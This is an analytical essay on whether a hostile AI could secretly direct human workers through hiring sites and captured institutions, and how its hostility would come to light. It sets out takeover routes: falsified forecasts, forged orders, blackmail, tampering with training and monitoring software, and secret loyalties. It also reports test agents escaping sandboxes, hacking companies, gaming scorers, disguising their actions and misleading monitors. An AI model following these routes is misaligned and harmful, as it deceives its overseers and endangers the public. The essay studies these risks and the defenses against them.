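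American and British intelligence knew what Khan's network was building because they had been watching it for several years. In October 2003 officials diverted a ship bound for Libya and found crates of SCOPE's parts on board. Libya gave up its program two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Tinner later said he had been helping the CIA. As far as is publicly known, no ordinary factory worker exposed the network.

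SCOPE's workers learned the truth only after the orders had stopped, so they had no chance to refuse them. The company cooperated with the police. In South Africa, the engineer Johan Meyer, whose workshop had built equipment for Libya, became a prosecution witness within days of his arrest. Some of the network's European engineers, however, had known what they were supplying and carried on for years for money. Most of the workers who knew stayed until the police came.

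### How long a secret survives

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a secret can last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that supposed plots such as a faked moon landing would have needed too many people to stay hidden. His model assumes that every informed person has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If *k* people know it throughout, the probability *F* that the secret has failed after *t* years is:

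*F* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *k* people leaks within a year. Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year, and the exponential converts that average into the chance of at least one leak by year *t*. His main estimate of *p* is 4.09 in a million.

With 1,000 informed people, the bracket is about 0.0041, which over five years gives 0.0204 expected leaks and a 2 percent chance of exposure. With 100,000, the bracket is about 0.336, which over the same period gives 1.68 expected leaks and an 81 percent chance of exposure. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the version for groups whose size changes over time, but the correction does not affect these figures. The formula gives strange results for enormous groups because the bracket can never exceed one, so even a billion informed people would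 have a 37 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year.

Grimes's results depend almost entirely on the leak rate, *p*, which he estimated from only three exposed secrets. His main figure comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees had known about it for six years, and that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. He knew this was far too many people, but chose the number to get a low leak rate, which favors the conspirators. If only 1,000 people had known, the same method would give a leak rate about 30 times higher, and the chance that 1,000 people would fail to keep a secret for five years would rise from 2 percent to 44 percent.

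The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, making people look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because it cannot include secrets that nobody has exposed. Grimes thought his generous head counts more than made up for this. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

Los Alamos provides a rough check on Grimes's main leak rate. It had a couple of thousand people at most, and at least three of them passed secrets to Moscow. Over two years, that is about 7 or 8 leakers per 10,000 people per year, nearly 200 times his rate. But his model counts only leaks that expose the secret to the public, and those three leaks did not.

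For a compartmentalized project the bigger problem is *k*, because, as Grimes notes, only people who know about the deception count. Suppose an AI employs 100,000 people and 50 of them know what the work is for. His main leak rate then gives a 0.1 percent chance of exposure over five years, compared with 81 percent if all 100,000 knew. The number of informed people could even be zero. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, needed scientists and officers who understood how the pieces fit together, but a capable AI could fit them together itself.

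With *k* at zero, the formula predicts that the secret will never leak, which cannot be right. Grimes modeled only leaks from insiders who already know the secret. His formula leaves out investigators, accidents, workers who learn the secret on the job, and outsiders who notice that something is missing, as Flerov did. It is useful against the idea that 100,000 people could knowingly keep an AI's secret for long, but it gives no good estimate of how long an AI could hide a secret from that many people.

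### Hiring through a website

Workers on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was employing them. Mehta and Deshkumar collected listings from the site, and most were open to remote workers.

Some of the listings show compartmentalization at a very small scale. One automated system posted seven tasks asking people to phone a public institution, such as a library, and confirm its opening hours. The worker would then send the answer to an address where software could read it directly. The call is harmless, and the worker could not tell what the information was for. Another account posted 20 tasks, typically less than half a minute apart. An AI that split a large job into errands like these would not need a cover story for each one.

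A later audit, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), found the same problem with employers' identities. It covered 981 listings from the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, almost a third asked workers to prove their identity, but the labels on employers' accounts could not show who had designed a task or who would benefit from it.

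None of this shows that an AI could run a large project this way. Mehta and Deshkumar studied advertisements posted over two weeks on a new website, and workers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 openings. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place. Unlike phoning a library for $25, building a chip factory takes thousands of skilled people who work together for years, talk over lunch and need to know how their parts connect.

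RentAHuman also can't show what workers would do if they learned that the AI hiring them was hostile. The site openly advertises that AI agents do the hiring, and it had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. Evidently many people don't mind working for an AI, at least for an errand. They might mind a great deal if they knew it was hostile, but nobody has tested that.

### State protection and physical traces

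Optimists can reply that these projects had state help, which a misaligned AI would lack. The Manhattan Project had a hidden budget, the FBI and the Espionage Act. When officials suspected that scientists at Berkeley were in contact with Soviet agents, they drafted them into the military where possible and posted them elsewhere, according to OSTI. An AI with only money cannot draft a scientist it suspects of leaking. The Soviet government could close off its institutes and stick to the tainted-meat story for 13 years. Khan ran a state laboratory in Pakistan, and the president pardoned him the day after his confession.

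A large project is also hard to hide. Planners designed Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but by 1945 more than 75,000 lived there, according to the National Park Service's *Stories of Oak Ridge*. The wartime government could leave a city that size off the map. Today commercial satellites would photograph it, and a private builder would need land, power connections and permits. Lee's objection about permits and curious local officials is therefore much stronger against an AI acting alone than it would have been against General Groves.

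These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could secretly build its own Oak Ridge, but they are less convincing if it doesn't need one. Khan's suppliers worked in ordinary factories that no state guarded, and their workers still did not realize what the parts were for. A physical trace also gives a project away only if someone finds it suspicious. Satellites can photograph a new data center or robot factory, but companies are building those openly, and the photograph would not show who controls the software inside.

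The traces in these cases helped investigators most when an informed person could explain them. Western governments suspected the Sverdlovsk plant for a decade before Pasechnik and later defectors described the program around it. If no human knew an AI's whole plan, there might be no one who could defect and describe it, and investigators would have to work it out from shipments, payments and computer records. An AI could also obtain a state's protection if it secretly controlled an agency that already had the power to classify its work.

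## Directing workers through captured institutions

An AI that controlled a classified agency, a power company or a chipmaker would not have to recruit anyone, because the staff already do what their managers tell them. Pessimists think captured institutions could supply far more labor than any hiring website, and the work would look like what large organizations do every day, such as laying cable, fitting cooling pumps and installing robots.

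### Ways into a chain of command

Advising an institution may be the least conspicuous way to capture it. Suppose a power company uses an AI to plan its maintenance. The AI recommends sending new transformers first to the lines that feed three data centers, and supports this with a demand forecast. A manager reads the forecast, agrees and signs the work orders. The crews then have genuine orders from a manager who believes they are justified. If the forecast is false, only someone who compares it with other data will find out.

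Forging or altering orders is a cruder method. An AI with access to a company's computers might change the quantity on a purchase order after a manager had approved it, or send an instruction in the manager's name. The deception fails once the manager and the recipient discuss the order, so it suits a quick task better than a years-long construction project.

An AI might also bribe, threaten or persuade executives. Their orders would be authentic, and a worker who called to check would be told that everything was in order. But a bribed or threatened executive would know that something was wrong. Grimes's model of leaks gives three such people about a 0.006 percent chance of exposing the secret in five years at its main leak rate, and only about 1 percent even at the much higher rate from Los Alamos. However, neither rate is based on people under blackmail, who have a strong reason to go to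 the police. Persuasion is safer for the AI, because an executive who sincerely thinks the plan is good for the firm has nothing to confess.

Companies may also give an AI authority openly. Fortune (2025) described managers asking chatbots whether to fire people, at a time when few companies had given staff coherent guidelines on using AI. Once a company has an AI schedule shifts and approve purchases, employees who follow its instructions are following company policy.

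### Shulman's subverted economy

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described capture on the scale of whole economies in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that the tools for controlling an AI are software. Developers use training software to correct an AI's behavior and interpretability tools to examine its internals. An AI that could hack the servers it ran on could tamper with both. Its supervisors would then get what Shulman called "happy reports", believe they had made the AI safe, and give it more to do.

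People would go on building chip factories, computers and robots because they wanted them, and governments afraid of falling behind their rivals would approve largely automated armies. The takeover might become visible only when one of these armies disobeyed an order. Shulman thought the AIs would have good reason to wait for that moment, since there are only so many giant server farms and people can identify them. An AI that had captured the ordinary economy would not need to steal money. Shulman also considered an earlier attempt, in which AIs steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people, but he told Patel that nobody would build "a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars."

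Lee's objection about suspicious factory workers has little force here. The workers know they are making military robots but think the robots are for their own government. The factory has its permits, and local officials have probably met the chief executive. By the time the robots disobey, the AIs may no longer need the workers, so a strike would come too late.

The scenario depends heavily on every AI cooperating. Shulman assumed that all the AIs wanted a takeover and could coordinate, so none would report the others. If even one company's AI were honest, its reports might contradict the rest. The hacking would also have to stay hidden while people built an industrial base. Shulman thought robots might multiply fast enough for that to take months, but if Lee is right about robots, it would take many years. During that time, engineers restoring backups and tracing faults for ordinary reasons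 might discover the tampering. An inspector could also count the robots leaving a factory without trusting any computer, though the count would not show whose orders the robots would follow.

### Loyal to a plotter, or to nobody

A person could also give an AI a hidden loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, and Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Like the optimists, the paper starts from the fact that anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, that check would disappear.

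One of the paper's routes to a coup is through secret loyalties in AI systems. The head of an AI company, for example, might train its systems to appear to serve every customer while covertly serving him. Armies and ministries would then install the systems of their own accord. AI already helps design new AI, so a secretly loyal system might also pass its loyalty to its successors.

A misaligned AI inside a ministry would look much the same to the people working there as one secretly loyal to a person, and an audit that could find a secret loyalty might also find the AI's own hidden aims. But a secret loyalty starts with at least one person who knows about it, and a colleague can report that person. A misaligned AI may have no human accomplice. It might also use a plotter's coup for its own ends. The plotter cannot easily ask his staff to watch the AI, because they would learn about the plot,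 so he has to trust it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that managers will hand authority to AI even if no person or AI is scheming to take it, because companies that keep strict human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI make faster decisions. Companies can also copy AI workers cheaply and avoid most of the wage and safety rules that apply to human workers. Companies that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it, which makes automation still more likely.

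Payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people has kept the economy roughly in line with what people want, partly because workers can strike or refuse to join industries they dislike. Strikes and refusals would matter much less to an industry that could staff itself with AI. The optimists are counting on the same leverage, but in this scenario workers gradually lose it before they have an enemy to use it against.

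But if the change happens openly, people can debate it and pass laws while they still have that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Companies that profit from automation would spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If a misaligned AI arrived late in this process, software would already be directing much of the economy.

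People have sometimes pushed back successfully, at least on a small scale. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism on Wikipedia and has sometimes overruled human contributors. After the contributors objected, its developers limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. These contributors knew they were dealing with a bot, could see which edits it had reversed, and had no wages to lose.

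### A shop with an AI manager

Employees at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, have worked for an AI manager since April 2026. The startup Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's 13th day, lists the bank account, purchasing, email, the phone system and hiring among the things it controls.

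Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that saying so in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". By April 20 the shop's lead employee was talking openly to a reporter about the experiment, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). So at least some of the staff knew by then that an AI was giving them instructions.

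In August, Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) reported in TIME that Luna had fired one of its human workers. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to look for it and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting from a human manager, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

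Humans therefore controlled much more than the headlines suggested. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages. In its launch announcement, the company promised, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It has also said that its managers step in only when Luna does something illegal or unethical (Ynetnews, *AI agent put in charge of human workers*), but they evidently stepped in over lateness too.

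The staff did not always do as Luna told them. The employee it later fired once asked to buy snacks with the company card, and bought them even after Luna had withdrawn its permission, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs also runs with an AI manager, the baristas noticed that it had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and they put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. But when two customers visited the San Francisco shop while Luna was offline, the employee there could not take their money because nobody had authorized it, according to The Next Web. Workers can tell that an order for eggs makes no sense in a kitchen without a stove, but they would have much less reason to question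 an order to install another rack of servers.

Ynetnews reported that some of Luna's employees called working for an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting". But the shop still had human staff in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered the aftermath of the firing. This shows that some people will knowingly take instructions from an AI when a human company pays them for harmless work, but it is not evidence that they would do so for a hostile AI.

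The model behind Luna also seems to have changed. In August, The Next Web identified it as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star as Claude Opus 4.8. By December, a screen in the shop showed Claude Fable 5.2, according to a KQED photograph. The staff's boss was still called Luna, so they might not have been able to tell if an intruder had made the change instead of the company.

### The plot of July 20, 1944

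The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944 took control of part of the army for an afternoon. They used Operation Valkyrie, a plan Hitler had approved for putting down an uprising by foreign forced laborers. It relied on the Replacement Army, the training and guard units inside Germany. The conspirators secretly rewrote the plan so that these units would seize the government. Their orders would announce that Hitler was dead and that a clique of Nazi party leaders was trying to grab power, so soldiers who joined the coup would think they were defending the state.

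Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at about 12:40 p.m. Stauffenberg saw the blast, assumed Hitler was dead and flew to Berlin. General Erich Fellgiebel, the signals chief at the headquarters, was supposed to cut it off from the outside world. He saw Hitler alive and got word to Berlin that the attempt had failed. The conspirators there hesitated for about three hours. Five days earlier, they had sent out the first Valkyrie alert too soon. No bomb went off that day, and they had to pass the alert off as an exercise.

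At around 4 p.m., after Stauffenberg's party had landed and phoned to say that Hitler was dead, the conspirators began issuing the orders. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army, telephoned Hitler's headquarters, learned that Hitler had survived, and refused to take part. The conspirators locked him up and issued orders in his name.

Many units obeyed. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion had sealed off the government quarter by about 6:30 p.m. In Vienna and Prague, officers began detaining party and SS officials. But Hans Hagen, an officer with Remer's battalion, doubted the story and went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. At about the same time, German radio announced that Hitler was alive. Remer went to see Goebbels at around 7 p.m. Goebbels called Hitler's headquarters and handed Remer the receiver, and Hitler asked whether Remer recognized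 his voice. Remer did, because they had met before. Hitler ordered him to crush the revolt, and Remer turned his troops against the conspirators.

The coup collapsed over the next few hours. Loyal officers retook the conspirators' headquarters at around 11 p.m., and soon after midnight Fromm had Stauffenberg and three others shot. It took longer in Paris, where German troops arrested about 1,200 SS and security police late in the evening, hours after the radio announcement, because their commander belonged to the plot. The troops released the prisoners early the next morning.

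Thousands of soldiers worked for the conspirators while they believed a lie, and most stopped within hours of learning the truth. This supports the optimists less than it first appears to, because these soldiers, unlike the crowds and strikers who have resisted other coups, changed sides by obeying orders. Few of them had to refuse one. Remer began following orders from a higher authority, and his men went on obeying Remer. The soldiers in Paris kept working for the conspirators for longer because their own commander did.

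The reversal was also fast because the pretext depended on the claim that Hitler was dead. Remer had sworn a personal oath to Hitler, and a call on Goebbels's telephone, which still worked, could show him that Hitler was alive. Although the conspirators had allies in charge of army signals, they could not silence everyone. They sent soldiers to occupy the Berlin broadcasting center, but the major in command had no radio engineers, and the station's staff kept it on the air with equipment he did not know about.

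An AI that controlled communications could do better than the plotters did. It would know about the hidden equipment, and it could cut off Goebbels's telephone or answer it in an imitation of Hitler's voice. Remer's test would then be worthless, and he would have to travel hundreds of kilometers to see Hitler in person. But to maintain the deception, the AI would have to control every telephone, radio and messenger that could carry the truth, and one officer who had just flown in from East Prussia could expose it.

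A patient AI would avoid depending on a claim like that. If it had persuaded a minister that the country needed more automated factories, an official who checked with the minister in person would hear that the orders were genuine, so nobody in that ministry would get the sudden correction that Remer got.

### Checking orders without refusing them

A worker who suspects capture has a harder problem than Remer did, because there may be no one of higher rank giving a different order. The worker would have to disobey an order that looks lawful. Soldiers may have a duty to refuse an order to commit an obvious crime, but installing a transformer is not a crime.

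Most strange orders are innocent. Suppose a company's staff receive 1,000 odd-looking orders in a year and one of them comes from a hostile AI. A worker who refused all of them would be wrong 999 times and would soon be fired. Now suppose the staff have an independent check that catches 90 percent of hostile orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. It would flag about 11 orders, each with roughly a 1 in 12 chance of being hostile. That chance is too low to justify a mutiny, but an investigator could look into all 11. Hagen and Remer similarly went to ask before they decided whether to disobey.

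A second signature is one such check. It works well against a forged order or a single bribed executive. If two managers each miss one bad order in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the same AI's summary, they may miss the same ones. Andon Labs goes further in its Y Combinator company profile, *Andon Labs*, calling safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Luna's firing is a poor test of that claim, since the people who reviewed the decision had also prompted it.

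Auditors face the same difficulty when an AI writes both the records and the summary of the records. They do better when they count the physical goods and call suppliers on phone numbers they found themselves. Other AI systems could also help. When a Fortune editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, an Andon Labs purchasing agent refused to accept it as official authorization, according to Lichtenberg. But if an AI had captured the purchasing agent as well, the agent would have accepted the forged letter.

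Whistleblowers can report problems that no audit covers, but only if they notice something wrong, and the manager who signed for the transformers has seen only a plausible forecast. A colleague who does have suspicions may have nobody safe to tell, because the company's complaints office may use the same AI to sort its messages. Legal protection against dismissal would encourage workers to report suspicions they could not prove, and a right to pause a job while somebody checks it would mean they did not have to refuse it outright.

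Workers who suspect that their institution has been captured can take their suspicion to a rival agency. An army, a police force and a financial regulator keep separate records, and each would have its own reasons to look into another's odd behavior. This protection weakens as the agencies start buying their AI from the same few companies, because a single hidden flaw or loyalty could then affect all of them. Agencies would be much harder to capture together if they used different AI systems and kept some staff who could check the important facts without AI.

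## How an AI's hostility would become known

Staff at a captured power company or ministry will keep following orders until somebody finds out who is behind them. The optimist argument therefore holds only if the AI is exposed and people blame it rather than someone else. Both depend partly on when the AI has reason to stop hiding.

### Waiting or striking early

In the scenario Shulman described to Patel, the AIs stay hidden at first because people could physically destroy their servers until the AIs controlled society or had a base that could survive without people. Karnofsky also expected hostile AIs to wait. In Cold Takes, he compared them to a population on the edge of revolt, whose members mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to rise together and win.

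The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a framework for this choice. An AI compares what it expects from a takeover attempt with the best it could get by behaving well. The comparison depends on its chance of success, on how much it dislikes failure, and on any inhibitions it has about steps such as lying or killing. If the AI reasons in expected values, and *S*, *F* and *B* are the values it puts on success, failure and good behavior, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success *p* satisfies:

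*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure −100 and good behavior 0. Misbehaving is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. But if its developer is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, good behavior might be worth −80, and any chance above 10 percent would be enough.

Developers currently replace AI models quickly, which might lead an AI to act early. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September 22 METR had published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. An AI might also act early because a rival AI with other goals was catching up or investigators were close to finding it.

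Even so, waiting often gives the AI better odds. Suppose an attempt today has a 5 percent chance of success and an attempt next year has a 60 percent chance. An AI that regards every outcome except success as equally bad should wait if its chance of lasting the year undetected and in use is more than about 1 in 12. It could accept worse odds of survival if it expected to pass its goals on to its successor.

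However, Shulman also pointed out that waiting has a drawback for the AI. As long as people control the training software, they can correct any hostile act they see. The AI therefore has to keep producing work that passes human evaluation while it conspires, and some of that work may be research on catching AIs like itself. It can avoid this only by taking over the software that evaluates it, and a failed attempt could expose it.

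Carlsmith's framework also shows that an AI that cares only about finishing a task today would not bother to hide. It has no use for a takeover that takes years, but it may still do obvious damage while doing the task. The AI systems that broke into real companies in 2026 seem to have been of this kind.

### From suspicion to common knowledge

Exposure usually happens in steps. First, one person or a small group privately suspects that the AI is hostile. Then a public report lets anyone read the evidence. Finally, the hostility becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that others know about it, and so on.

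Imagine 40 technicians who maintain the cooling in a data center. Each would walk out on a hostile AI, but only if at least 25 others did too. One of them notices a row of servers that no customer has rented. She can ask her manager about it or quit, but if she quits, the company will hire someone else. Then a newspaper reports that a hostile AI is running those servers, and all 40 technicians read it at home. A few resign. The others go to work because they don't know who else has read the story or believed it. The next morning, a union official reads it aloud at the shift change. Each technician has now watched the other 39 hear the news, which makes a joint walkout possible even though they have learned nothing new about the AI. Those who want to stop may still have trouble coordinating.

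A suspicion can also fail to reach the people who could act on it. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using an unauthorized message board and accessing the internet when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests, and within a week agents from those tests were attacking another company.

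### Four explanations for one attack

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harmful act, and with what intent. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the break-in has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have malfunctioned, for example by mistaking the hospital for a practice target. A customer may have misused an ordinary AI service. A criminal gang or a state may have built the agent for such attacks. Or the agent may be pursuing hostile aims of its own.

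Investigators would need several kinds of evidence to tell these apart, and most of it is in private hands:

| Evidence | What it can help settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's instructions | Whether a person asked for the attack | Whoever ran the AI, and the company hosting it |
| Logs of its actions | What it did, and whether it stopped on reaching a real target | Whoever ran it, and partly the victim |
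| Its written reasoning | What it said it was trying to do | Whoever ran it, or its developer |
| A working copy of the model | Whether it does the same thing in other circumstances | Its developer, or anyone if the model is public |
| Account and payment records | Who rented the computers | Cloud companies and banks |

An investigator would normally suspect a person first, because people often misuse AI. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first large cyberattack run mostly by AI. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) described a beginner who did much the same on a smaller scale. A hostile AI could therefore avoid suspicion at first.

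### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The tests were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and, while trying to cheat on the test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public learned about it in stages:

- **July 9 to 13:** The agents attacked Hugging Face.
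- **July 16:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible.
- **July 20:** OpenAI, investigating an alert from the day before, connected its own agents to the attack. It said so publicly the next day.
- **July 29:** Hugging Face attributed the attack to two OpenAI agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).
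- **August 26:** An outside investigation put the number at about 700.

The victim therefore knew within days that an AI had attacked it, but could not tell whose AI it was. OpenAI could identify whose it was because it had the other half of the records.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on September 9.

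News outlets reported similar incidents involving other developers' models. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August, and The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September.

These dates offer evidence for both sides. One victim's report led to a series of disclosures in about two months, which suggests that exposure can spread quickly once people start looking. But the January break-in went unreported for almost eight months, even though Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done and the evidence was in the company's own files. An AI that was trying to hide its actions could presumably avoid exposure for longer.

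### Judging what the models intended

Anthropic changed its mind about intent within six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, saying they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

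In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions.

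Researchers then reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright in a message that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of runs.

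This looks more like indifference to harm than a wish to cause it, since an AI that wanted to do harm would have no reason to stop when told that its target was real. But a careful hostile AI might stop if it suspected a test. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers said its answer would stay private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what such results meant and what it means for a model to hold a belief.

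Mythos 5's explanations also misled an AI monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could see only the actions.

The inquiry at OpenAI had further problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported a somewhat different motive, stealing the test's solutions.

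In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents successfully disguised actions they had taken. These were small trials, and the agents said they meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But a hostile AI with the same skill could falsify the evidence that investigators rely on. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though other copies of Sol had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

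Conditions for judging intent were favorable because the developers admitted responsibility, kept most of the records and gave outsiders access. If an AI had secretly taken control of its developer, it might also control the evidence.

### Two cyberattacks with a false trail

States do not hand over their logs after a cyberattack, so these attacks show how attribution works when the culprit is trying to avoid blame. On June 27, 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, like ordinary ransomware, but paying did not recover the files. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on February 15, 2018, more than seven months after the attack.

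By then Russian military hackers had struck again. On February 9, 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, a program later named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and wireless network. Its makers had planted clues pointing to North Korea. The Washington Post reported on February 24 that American intelligence officials suspected Russia. On March 8 the security firm Kaspersky showed that one of the clues did not match the rest of the program and had been forged. The United States charged six Russian officers over both attacks on October 19, 2020, more than two and a half years after the Olympics.

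Experts took about a month to see through the disguise used in the 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack. The formal accusation took much longer, and workers deciding whether to stop working might wait for one. Investigators already suspected Russia and could compare the attack with earlier ones by known Russian units. They would have less evidence to compare if the attacker were an AI that had never attacked anyone before.

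An AI could gain more by framing someone else for an attack than by only hiding its own role. If Americans blamed China, they might build more data centers and automated weapons to defend themselves, and the AI would get more human labor just when the optimists expect it to get less.

### One copy, one model or all AI

After people identify an AI as the attacker, they still have to decide which AIs to stop working for. Blaming a single copy makes little sense if other copies would do the same, but copies do not always behave alike. Wijk and colleagues found that during the main attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. OpenAI described others that read the same board and refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

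People who blame a whole model blame all its copies, but even closely related models can behave differently. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest that a boycott of every Claude model would treat quite different systems alike.

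A boycott that is too narrow leaves the hostile AI's other copies running. In Shulman's scenario, where all the AIs are cooperating, even a boycott of one company would be too narrow. A boycott of all AI would cover every copy, but it would also shut down honest systems that hospitals and investigators need, so fewer people would join it. A hostile AI could exploit this tradeoff by letting people catch one "rogue" copy and offering to help them hunt for more.

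### Who stopped using the systems

The developers themselves initiated the best-known stoppages of 2026. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. OpenAI locked away the main model behind the attack and paused some training, then paused training of its latest models in September after disclosing that it was reviewing more incidents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). OpenAI's products stayed available throughout.

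No large customer boycott, staff walkout or government ban seems to have followed. More than a hundred technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for joint defense against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). METR's president testified to the US Senate on September 30. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to analyze the attack because the leading commercial models' safety rules blocked its requests.

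Karnofsky had predicted something like this in 2022, when he wrote in Cold Takes that scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble would not make the world stop using AI. But the 2026 incidents are weak evidence of what people would do about a hostile AI. The models were trying to pass tests, the known damage was limited, and the developers presented the incidents as problems they could fix. Customers had much less reason to leave than they would if an AI were trying to overthrow their government.

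### Acts that leave little doubt

Karnofsky also thought that the nature of the threat "could easily remain ambiguous" even after AIs had set up their own headquarters. This became more believable in 2026, when a developer with nearly all the evidence still misjudged its own model's behavior at first.

An AI's hostility would be harder to doubt after a mass killing. If armed robots in several cities began shooting people and ignored orders to stop, few witnesses would think it was an ordinary software error. Some would suspect that a foreign state had hacked the robots, but that explanation would be less plausible if every major power's robots were doing the same.

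Other kinds of mass killing could leave much more doubt. An engineered virus does not reveal who made it. For a decade, Western governments could not prove where the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from, and scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. An AI that released a virus might kill millions of people while the survivors blamed a laboratory, a terrorist group or nature.

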